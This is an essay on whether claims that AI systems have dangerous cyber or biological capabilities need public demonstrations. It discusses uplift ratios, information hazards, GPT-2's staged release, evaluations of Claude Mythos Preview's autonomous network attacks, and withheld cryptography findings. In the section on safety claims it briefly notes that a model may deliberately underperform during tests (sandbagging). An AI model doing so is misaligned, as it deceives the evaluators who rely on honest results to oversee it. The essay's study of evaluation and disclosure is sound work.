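# Should Claims of Dangerous AI Capability Require Public Proof-of-Concept Demonstrations?

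## What is being claimed, and what a demonstration would prove

A dangerous-capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic made such a claim on 5 December 2026, when they jointly announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement named no algorithm, and the companies withheld their methods. Johnson (2026) observed in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the public could not tell whether the flaws only weakened the standards in question or broke them. Speculation grew more dire as a result. Publishing the attack would have ended the speculation, but it might also have taught others how to carry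 it out. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described the difficulty as warning the public without feeding panic or helping adversaries.

People who doubt a claim like this usually ask for a proof of concept, a working example that shows the claimed capability is possible, such as exploit code (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) or a completed experiment. A laboratory can keep a proof of concept private or show it to only a few people. It becomes a public demonstration when the claimant publishes it in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it.

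### Four claims that run together

The claim that a model "can do something dangerous" may mean any of four things, and good evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

| Claim | In cybersecurity | In biology |
|---|---|---|
| The model produced a certain output | It wrote a program that looks like an attack | It answered a hard question about a failed virology experiment |
| The output works under test conditions | The program takes over a machine on a practice network | A scientist follows the answer and a harmless experiment succeeds |
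| The model gives real people uplift | Attackers break into more test networks with the model than without it | Beginners complete more laboratory tasks with the model than without it |
| The uplift makes serious harm more likely | Real companies suffer more damaging intrusions | The yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic rises |

In the cryptography announcement, the companies claim an output, but they say only that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which leaves open how much of the work the models did. They did not describe a working attack or discuss whether a less skilled person could mount one with a model's help, and they denied any immediate threat to the public.

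A transcript or a file the model wrote is enough to prove the claim about output, if readers trust the record of how it was produced. It does not show how many attempts came before it or how often an ordinary user would get the same answer. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities in language models, argues that no single measure can represent the danger. One model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, while another may refuse nearly every request but give usable help on the few it answers. Red-teaming, which means trying to draw harmful output from a model, mostly tests only the output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exercise ends once harmful content appears, without establishing whether a user could have done anything with it.

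A test can show whether the output works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, ran one in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how Anthropic's model attacked a simulated company network in which a full takeover took 32 steps. The model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. This is a full proof of concept, since the model carried out the attack and took over the network. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say for sure whether the attack would have succeeded against a well-defended system.

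By December, part of that reservation no longer applied. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models took over a network that had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network still had no active defenders. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, but not what a member of the public could get them to do.

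Biological capability is slower to test because someone has to carry out the model's written advice in a laboratory. If a trained virologist follows that advice on a harmless experiment and it works, the advice was probably sound. But a beginner might have failed with the same advice, and the model might have given worse advice about a dangerous agent.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI system than with the tools they already had. It is a comparison, so a single working example cannot establish it. Vaccaro and colleagues write it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the AI system and H is the performance of people who have only search engines, documents and other ordinary tools. They also ask for a test of the AI system alone, to separate collaboration from cases where a person merely passes on the model's finished answer.

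AISI's network tests are of this last kind, AI alone. For the April network, AISI estimated the human effort at about 20 hours instead of using a comparison group. Uplift also depends on who is using the model. Someone with no skill who can direct a model through the whole attack gains a new ability. In that case H is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a signal for the closest scrutiny. An expert with the same model may save only a few days.

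The ratio alone can mislead. A rise from 1 person in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives U = 5, and so does a rise from 10% to 50%, although the second adds far more capable people. The ratio also depends on what counts as "ordinary tools". Once capable models are free to download, a new model's uplift is smaller when measured against them than against a search engine, so a claimant can make the figure look large or small by choosing the baseline.

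No laboratory can demonstrate the claim about serious harm, short of the harm itself. It rests on a risk model, and Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how much such a model has to assume. His has six parts:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could do the laboratory work
- what share the authorities would stop
- what share would try in a given year
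- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people would then die

A capability test mainly provides evidence about the share of people who could do the laboratory work. Righetti considers a future system that raises this share by 10 percentage points among science and engineering graduates and also helps with planning. He estimates that, without further safeguards, such a system would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range with the system is 0.15% to about 13%. Without it, the range reaches 1.4%, which is above his central estimate with the system.

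Other forecasts differ in how much they raise the risk of harm for a given gain in capability. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked people to imagine a trial in which 25% of beginners with AI models succeeded at core laboratory tasks, against 5% of those without. Given this fivefold uplift, the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. In the survey behind *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% assuming models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The events and conditions differ, so the multipliers are not strictly comparable, but all of them come from judgement. Forecasts moved less when Parry and colleagues told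 their forecasters that an actual trial had found no significant uplift from mid-2025 models. The median risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change their figure.

### Three demands

Someone who says "prove it" may want to see that the result exists, have outsiders check it, or have outsiders repeat it, and only the last requires giving them the full method.

Suppose a laboratory says that its model has broken a cipher. The laboratory can show that the break exists by asking outsiders to set a puzzle that only a working attack could solve, then publishing the solution. Anyone can confirm the solution without learning how the laboratory found it. To have the attack itself checked, the laboratory can let a few cryptographers read it in confidence. It has to publish the attack if others are to repeat it.

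An attack that cuts a billion years of computing to a million is a real mathematical discovery, but it is still too slow to solve the puzzle, so somebody has to read the argument to assess it. A solved puzzle also doesn't show who or what found the attack, and a claim about AI depends on that as much as on the attack itself.

Biology has fewer short proofs of this sort. A photograph of a culture dish is weak evidence on its own, so outsiders would have to inspect laboratory records or watch the work. For a claim about uplift, the claimant can publish the success rate in each group and give auditors the protocol and raw data. The claimant needs to release the tasks and prompts only if others are to rerun the trial, and even that may be safe if the tasks are harmless.

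Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a proposal for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. If release is safe, authors would publish enough for anyone to rerun the evaluation. If it is not, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary with reasons for the redactions. Authors who cannot show their evidence to anyone could still mention the claim, but could not use it to support a conclusion such as "this model is below the threshold of concern". This last rule would also work well for claims of danger, because it lets people make a claim without proof but limits how much anyone should rely on it.

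### Information hazards

The usual reason for refusing a demand for a public demonstration is that it would pose an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, the definition doesn't cover the harm done if a laboratory exaggerates and markets fall.

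The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six forms in which hazardous information can spread, and three of them matter most here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, when a well-prepared reader can work out the details alone. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information, even if it is already in print. An adversary must search among many possible ways of doing harm, and drawing attention to one shortens the search.

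These kinds of hazard roughly correspond to what a claimant might hold back. Publishing a full method releases data. Naming a weak algorithm would show attackers where to look, even without a method. Proving only that a result exists is also risky because, as Bostrom notes, demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. Concealment can be risky too, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

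Bostrom catalogues the harms that information can cause but expressly declines to weigh them against the benefits of openness. A claimant who invokes an information hazard must therefore still argue that the harm outweighs those benefits. The argument should also specify the kind of hazard. A data hazard is a reason to withhold the method, but not by itself a reason to withhold the result or exclude reviewers.

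### Claims of safety

When a company announces that its model is "below the threshold" for some danger, it is claiming that the model lacks a dangerous capability. That is harder to prove than the presence of one. A single success proves that a model can do a task, but repeated failures may only prove that the testers used poor prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that performance depends so heavily on the particular test examples and prompts that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. A model may also underperform on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

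In AISI's April evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which centred on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI also found that the model's performance kept improving up to the largest computing budget tested, and expected further gains beyond it. A model that fails at one budget may therefore succeed at a larger one.

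Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that safety claims suffer from an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, they say, a more consequential claim brings a stronger expectation that others can rerun the work, but in frontier AI safety the reverse is often true. One of their examples is the statement that an external red team found no uplift above a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies almost never publish the test protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard the release of Claude Mythos Preview as being as cooperative as disclosure currently gets. It included a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations, but key sections of the risk report remained redacted and third parties could not reproduce the safety claims.

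Anyone who dismisses a warning because the laboratory would not show its evidence should, to be consistent, also discount a reassurance given without evidence. Reassurances can be just as hard to document, because the prompts and test materials outsiders would need to rerun a safety evaluation may be hazardous to publish.

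## Why skeptics ask to be shown

A laboratory that says its model is dangerous is also saying that the model is powerful. Customers and investors hear that the laboratory has overtaken its rivals, journalists cover the story, and lawmakers ask the laboratory what the rules should be. Researchers outside the companies also have an incentive to warn of danger, since a group that studies a danger may lose its funding if the danger turns out to be small. The warnings may still be true, but the people who make them benefit whether or not they are right, so skeptics want evidence that doesn't depend on the claimant's word.

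Some people who ask for evidence take the dangers seriously. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". He wanted them to disclose dangerous capabilities sooner so the public would have more time to prepare.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

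In *Propaganda or science* (2023), 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, attacked the evidence about AI and bioweapons in detail. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk they could find in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI arguing that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly.

1a3orn argued that good evidence must satisfy two principles. The "principle of substitution" requires that a model provide information people could not easily get from textbooks, videos or a search engine. The "blocker principle" requires that lacking this information be a significant part of what stops people from making a weapon. If materials and laboratory work account for 99.9% of the difficulty, a perfect chatbot removes only the remaining 0.1%.

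The first principle in effect requires the baseline in the uplift ratio, which the experiments lacked. In the one that other papers cited most, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic and got alarming answers, but no second group tried the same thing with a search engine. A follow-up study also had no such group. 1a3orn thought the best evidence in the chain came from Anthropic, whose outside experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. The company concluded that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with internet access alone. It published this conclusion without the data, so readers could not tell how large the effect was or whether the experts had spent as long with a search engine.

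1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, had funded much of this research. Apart from Anthropic's unseen data, 1a3orn found no step in the process that might have led to the conclusion that open models were safe. A study is not evidence for a warning if it would have supported that warning whatever the facts were.

Readers disputed parts of this. The policy paper was about future models and stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing ones were already too risky. One reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded work arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. These replies weaken the suggestion that Open Philanthropy bought the conclusion. But the follow-up study still lacked a comparison group, and one of its authors conceded that, without one, it did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk.

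In the same discussion, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization whose staff had worked on both experiments, explained that people in the field often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share. The employee admitted that someone who has misread a dangerous example "is still wrong". If the evidence is secret, outsiders can't point out the mistake, so it can survive for years and other people may base policy on it.

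1a3orn replied that an organization seeking laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach", and that it should say what would prove it wrong and pay critics it trusts to examine its work. The SecureBio employee answered that laws about nuclear secrets and spying often rest on intelligence the public never sees. That is true, but courts and legislatures can demand to see a government's intelligence, whereas a private organization can refuse to share its evidence.

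In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, describes a similar problem outside AI. He examines the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Thorstad writes that he had trouble getting people who accept such figures to tell him directly what the threat was, so he collected experts' reasons for doubt and checked whether Ord's arguments overcame them. He found mostly familiar facts about biological risk that both sides accept, and few detailed arguments for the 1 in 30 figure.

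Thorstad also objects to Ord's choice of facts. Ord describes how many scientists the Soviet bioweapons program employed and how much it stockpiled, but not how far it fell short of a weapon that could change a battle. Someone with secret evidence can select facts even more freely, because nobody else knows what is missing.

Thorstad holds that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". A reader objected that if the danger comes from what amateur biologists could do in 2085, nobody can have empirical support for it yet. This objection has some force for claims about the distant future, but much less when a laboratory says what its model can do today, because the laboratory can test the model.

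Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, asks for evidence because he suspects that the companies understate the danger. Transformer quotes him calling most of their safety plans "inadequate, barely better than nothing". In 2025 he complained that their evaluation reports mostly did not support their conclusions. For example, OpenAI published results from four biology tests of its model o3, which matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them. OpenAI still concluded that o3 had not reached its high-risk threshold, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily explain how it interprets its results, and such an explanation would not give anyone instructions for making a biological weapon.

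False alarms are another reason to ask for evidence early. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, says that some experts responded to the first warnings about chatbots and bioweapons by calling for a ban on open models. In January 2024, the research organization RAND reported that the models available at the time did not increase the risk of a biological attack. ITIF took this as a lesson about premature regulation. In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still found research on the subject immature and often speculative.

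In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their newest models were close to helping non-experts make bioweapons. These models were much stronger than the ones RAND had tested, so RAND's finding was weak evidence about them. But people who had dismissed the first warnings as hype could easily dismiss the new ones as hype too.

### GPT-2

The best-known alarm of this kind came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue for several paragraphs in fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse. OpenAI released a research paper, samples and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model. It called that decision an experiment and said it was not sure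 the decision was right.

OpenAI had shown samples of the model's output, the most famous of which was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes that OpenAI said it had picked from ten attempts. Its claim about harm was still a forecast, because it had not shown that the model would give propagandists more capability than they already had. They could already hire people to write false stories, and OpenAI had no trial comparing the two methods.

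Many machine-learning researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce it. Because OpenAI withheld the full model, outsiders could not reproduce its results or test whether the model was dangerous.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019 while it watched for misuse and let a few universities study the model. Withholding the full model delayed others only for a limited time. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, released their own model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train.

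OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of its writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so by then withholding only the largest version made little difference.

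No wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed, which is good evidence that the model was not very dangerous, although some misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI was not necessarily foolish to expect trouble from machine-written text, because cheap synthetic spam and fake news did become common once better models existed. The skeptics were right about GPT-2, but their argument did not apply to later models. They have still cited GPT-2 since then as an example of a laboratory calling a harmless model too dangerous to release.

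### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic made a larger and much better supported claim in 2026. On 7 April, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that AI models could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it would give access to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could secure their own software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations.

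Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. In FreeBSD, a related system, Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw and written an exploit that gave full control of a server, with no human help after the first request. On known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. They also reported that Mythos Preview could not turn any of the remotely triggered flaws it found in the Linux kernel into a working attack.

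These examples covered a tiny part of the claim. Software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic would not describe the rest. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. For some of the hidden reports, they published commitments, which are short codes that let readers check later that nobody has changed a document. They promised to release each report within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In April, the public had some impressive examples chosen by Anthropic but could not check the very large number of flaws it claimed to have found.

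When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers, the programmer Simon Willison wrote the same day that the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests, and that releasing GPT-5.5 had not caused a catastrophe.

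The most quoted skeptic was Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, an open-source data-transfer tool included with Windows and macOS. Anthropic had promised him access to Mythos, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the model on his code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) stressed that it had found only one vulnerability, which was of low severity. He concluded that the hype had been mainly marketing and that the model was at most a little better than earlier tools.

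Stenberg's test was fair but narrow. His team had already used several AI scanners on curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, leans towards that explanation and takes the result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Later events make this less certain. In the autumn Stenberg (2026) announced that curl's October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the project's first high-severity one since 2023. He did not say what had found them, and some may have been in newer code. Mythos Preview and the older tools had all missed any that were already there in May.

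The partners' results were more favourable. A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that together they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

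Anthropic's own scan of open-source software allows a closer check. By its own estimate, the model had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity. Reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these:

| Result of the review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real flaw of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |

In April, Anthropic reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. A larger review in May upheld 62.4% of the ratings it examined and rejected the rest, either because the flaw was not real or because it was less serious. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but the April figure made the model's judgement look better than it later proved to be. The central claim still held, because if the May rate applies to the remaining findings, the scan found nearly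 3,900 serious flaws.

The model's own contribution is harder to measure. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations recorded 142% more high and critical flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

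The evidence on writing exploits was clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test that skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Some people who had found the two models equal had used results from an early version of Mythos, and others had used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Outside tests also found an advance. In AISI's first evaluation, apparently of the early version, Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos failed the industrial-control simulation in the first evaluation, but in a later AISI test the April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, as Epoch AI notes.

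The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different skills. The headlines were about how many flaws the model found, and Stenberg tested that. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained in May that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had concerned Anthropic most and was a primary reason for restricting it. A skeptic could be right that the model was no great advance at finding flaws and still be wrong about whether Anthropic should have released it.

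The findings also created work for maintainers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and developers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The curl team, tired of vulnerability reports from every source, stopped accepting them throughout July. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it gave qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models.

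### How much should a missing demonstration count?

An example with invented numbers shows how much to infer from a claimant's refusal to demonstrate. Suppose that, before any announcement, the chance that a laboratory's model has a certain dangerous capability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

The laboratory then announces the capability. If it is three times as likely to do so when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds that the claim is true rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

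Suppose the laboratory publishes no full demonstration. A laboratory with a false claim could never publish one, because it has nothing to demonstrate. Suppose also that 80% of laboratories with a true claim would withhold theirs to avoid teaching attackers. A refusal is then nearly as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. The odds that the claim is true fall from 3:9 to 2.4:9, so its probability drops only from 25% to 21%.

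Suppose the audience instead asks for a safe partial proof, such as a solved puzzle or a report from outside reviewers. Suppose also that 70% of laboratories with a true claim would provide one and no laboratory with a false claim could. If a laboratory provides none, the odds that its claim is true fall to 0.9 to 9. That lowers the probability from 25% to 9%, slightly below where it was before the announcement.

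Skeptics most often demand a full public demonstration, but asking for a safe proof would be more useful. Honest claimants have good reason to refuse a full public demonstration, so a refusal is weak evidence against them. Refusing a safe proof is stronger evidence, because honest claimants have much less reason to do it.

The result depends on the assumptions, and some of them are generous.

| Changed assumption | Probability that the claim is true |
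|---|---|
| Laboratories announce false claims as readily as true ones | 10% after the announcement |
| After past false alarms, an announcement is only 1.5 times likelier if true | 14% after the announcement |
| Only 20% of true claimants could offer a safe partial proof | 21% if none appears |
| 10% of false claimants could produce a convincing fake | 10% if none appears, 70% if one does |
| Developers have fixed the flaw, so only 10% of true claimants would still withhold a full demonstration | 3% if none appears |

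The second row estimates how many fewer people the same announcement persuades after earlier false alarms. The third may fit biology, where a safe test can take months of laboratory work and an honest claimant may have nothing ready to show. The fourth allows for cherry-picked examples and badly designed tests, which can make even a sincere claimant's proof misleading. The last row shows why skeptics should keep asking, since silence is responsible before developers fix a flaw but looks suspicious long afterwards.

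The example also treats a claim as either true or false, whereas Anthropic's April announcement made several claims. Its patched examples were strong evidence that the model could find and exploit flaws in real software. They were weaker evidence that thousands of other findings were serious, and they did not show that the model found flaws better than its predecessors would have with the same budget. The audience has to decide which claim a partial proof supports before adjusting its beliefs.

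### The cost of waiting

A claim with a 9% chance of being true may still deserve a response. Suppose the danger, if real, would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a precaution would halve that harm but cause 20 units of its own. At 9%, the precaution prevents 45 units of harm on average, more than twice what it causes. It is worth taking as long as the probability is above 4%. If the harm is also irreversible, as in a severe epidemic, acting once there is proof can't make up for the delay.

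Anthropic reasoned in roughly this way when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the company activated stricter protections against weapons misuse as a "precautionary and provisional" step. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model gave dangerous help, but had not shown that it did.

Skeptics answer that the same arithmetic could justify almost any alarm. If the imagined harm rises from 1,000 units to a million, the precaution is justified once its probability reaches 1 in 25,000. No test of a model could push a skeptic's estimate that low, so the claimant can win the argument by describing a worse catastrophe. Thorstad makes a related complaint about the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good by weighing evidence and costs. He says its members stress how enormous the number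 of future people may be more than they stress how tiny probabilities can be. Someone who puts a probability at 1 in 10,000 may sound cautious but has to justify that estimate as much as someone who puts it at 1 in 2.

Precautions can also do harm. 1a3orn argues that a serious case for banning open models would have to count the benefits lost, such as faster medical research. When a reader proposed temporary regulation until better studies were available, 1a3orn replied that most regulations do not turn out to be temporary. If so, a rule adopted in response to a false alarm could stay in place permanently, even after everyone had stopped believing the alarm.

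The skeptics are right that severity cannot replace evidence, but some precautions need less evidence than others. A company that holds back its own model bears much of the cost and can reverse the decision within days. A law against releasing such models would bind its competitors and deprive the public of their benefits, and it might make the company money as well as improve safety. The patched flaws that Anthropic published on 7 April were enough evidence to justify keeping Mythos Preview from general release while maintainers worked on the other flaws, but not to justify forbidding everyone else to release a comparable model.

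## What a public demonstration can give away

Anthropic could publish its patched examples in April because attackers could no longer do much with them. Most claimants have no patched example to show. They have to argue that a public demonstration would do more harm than disbelief, and a good argument answers five questions:

1. What would publication add to what attackers already know?
2. Who could use the method, and at what cost?
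3. Is there a defence, and how long would it take to deploy?
4. How soon would attackers find the method anyway?
5. How much does the announcement alone reveal?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. If attackers already have the method, or nobody could afford to use it, there is little reason to withhold it, and the later questions hardly matter.

### What attackers would gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether published research helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on what they call counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have the knowledge even if scientists did not publish it. This is similar to the baseline in a test of uplift, but the comparison is between having a document and not having it.

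The claimant should make this comparison for each part of the demonstration. If the general idea behind an attack has been in textbooks for decades but the steps that make it practical are new, the claimant can publish the background, the test results and perhaps the reasoning, and withhold only those steps.

Publishing a dangerous result mostly helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply it but not skilled enough to have found it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A competent criminal group might fall in this zone, while a large intelligence agency may already know about the flaw and a novice may be unable to follow the paper. AI moves both edges of the zone. A chatbot that explains a difficult paper and writes the code brings in less skilled attackers, while the most skilled may need the paper less because their own AI systems could find the result.

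Whether an attack is safe to publish can depend on the resources needed to carry it out. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published new findings about lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which some of the newest encryption is based. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) explained in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the proposed attack applies only to certain structured lattices. To threaten systems now in use, it would need a quantum computer and other resources "of astronomical proportions". Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the separate weaknesses whose details they are withholding. A likely reason for the different treatment is that no criminal has the resources to use the lattice attack, and cryptographers can study it for years before anyone could.

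### Defence and rediscovery

Publication also tells defenders what to fix, so the harm it does depends on how quickly they can act. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields. Software is a favourable case, because a company that has written a patch can send it to millions of computers at little cost. Fixing a flawed lock design means replacing the locks door by door. A vaccine against a new pathogen may take months or years to develop, and nobody has a reliable defence against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed their ideas about openness from computer security, where disclosure often favours defenders, and cannot assume that it will do so in AI.

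Claims about AI vary in which of these fields they resemble. If a model finds a bug in a browser, the browser's developers can patch it. If somebody finds a prompt that draws dangerous advice from a chatbot, the company can block it on its own servers but not on copies of the model that people have downloaded. A method for producing convincing fake video can't be patched, because its targets are people. A claimant should therefore ask what would stop the specific bug, prompt or method being demonstrated.

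The December findings show that a defence can already exist but take time to adopt. Post-quantum encryption, designed to resist quantum computers, does not share the weaknesses. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of sensitive government systems to adopt it faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expected attacks to improve. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A hospital or a small bank will probably need longer because, unlike them, it does not have plenty of engineers or know exactly what is wrong.

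Withholding a method delays attackers only until they find it themselves. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third well-equipped laboratory could do so too. Outsiders could better judge how soon that might happen if they knew the exact dates of discovery, but the companies are withholding those as well. If the second company found the flaws a week after the first, other laboratories may be close behind. A gap of five months would be more reassuring. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure while people prepare fixes, but she says nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within a handful of AI laboratories.

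Researchers sometimes say that they may as well publish because somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept this reasoning. The other researcher may be thinking the same way, in which case each publishes because of the other when both could have waited. If a second laboratory makes the same discovery and also keeps quiet, attackers gain nothing. The decision should depend on when somebody who would misuse the method, or sell it to someone who would, is likely to have it.

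### What the announcement alone reveals

A claimant who withholds the method still reveals that it exists. How much this encourages imitators depends on who makes the announcement. Anonymous accounts claim every week to have broken some cipher, and nobody changes their research plans in response. But when two leading laboratories make such a claim and a government agency acts on it, a rival can be fairly sure that searching for the method will not be a waste of effort.

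Reassurances also narrow an attacker's search. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their statement that post-quantum standards were safe, and that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. An attacker can use each of these claims to rule out places to look. The companies presumably decided that the hint was worth giving because defenders needed to know what they could safely move to.

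Saying less also has a drawback, because people guess. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) describes the rumours that preceded the announcement. Some apparently came from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI laboratories were holding back major discoveries. People were soon writing that encryption had been "cracked", though Mowshowitz says it has not been, as far as outsiders can tell. Visible secrecy can also draw attention to the secret. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

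### A timing model

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how defence, rediscovery and disbelief interact. Count days from the announcement:

- Defenders need D days to protect themselves once the claim has convinced them.
- Attackers need E days to build an attack once they have the method.
- If the claimant withholds the method, attackers find it themselves after R days.
- If the claimant withholds the method, disbelief delays defenders by s days.

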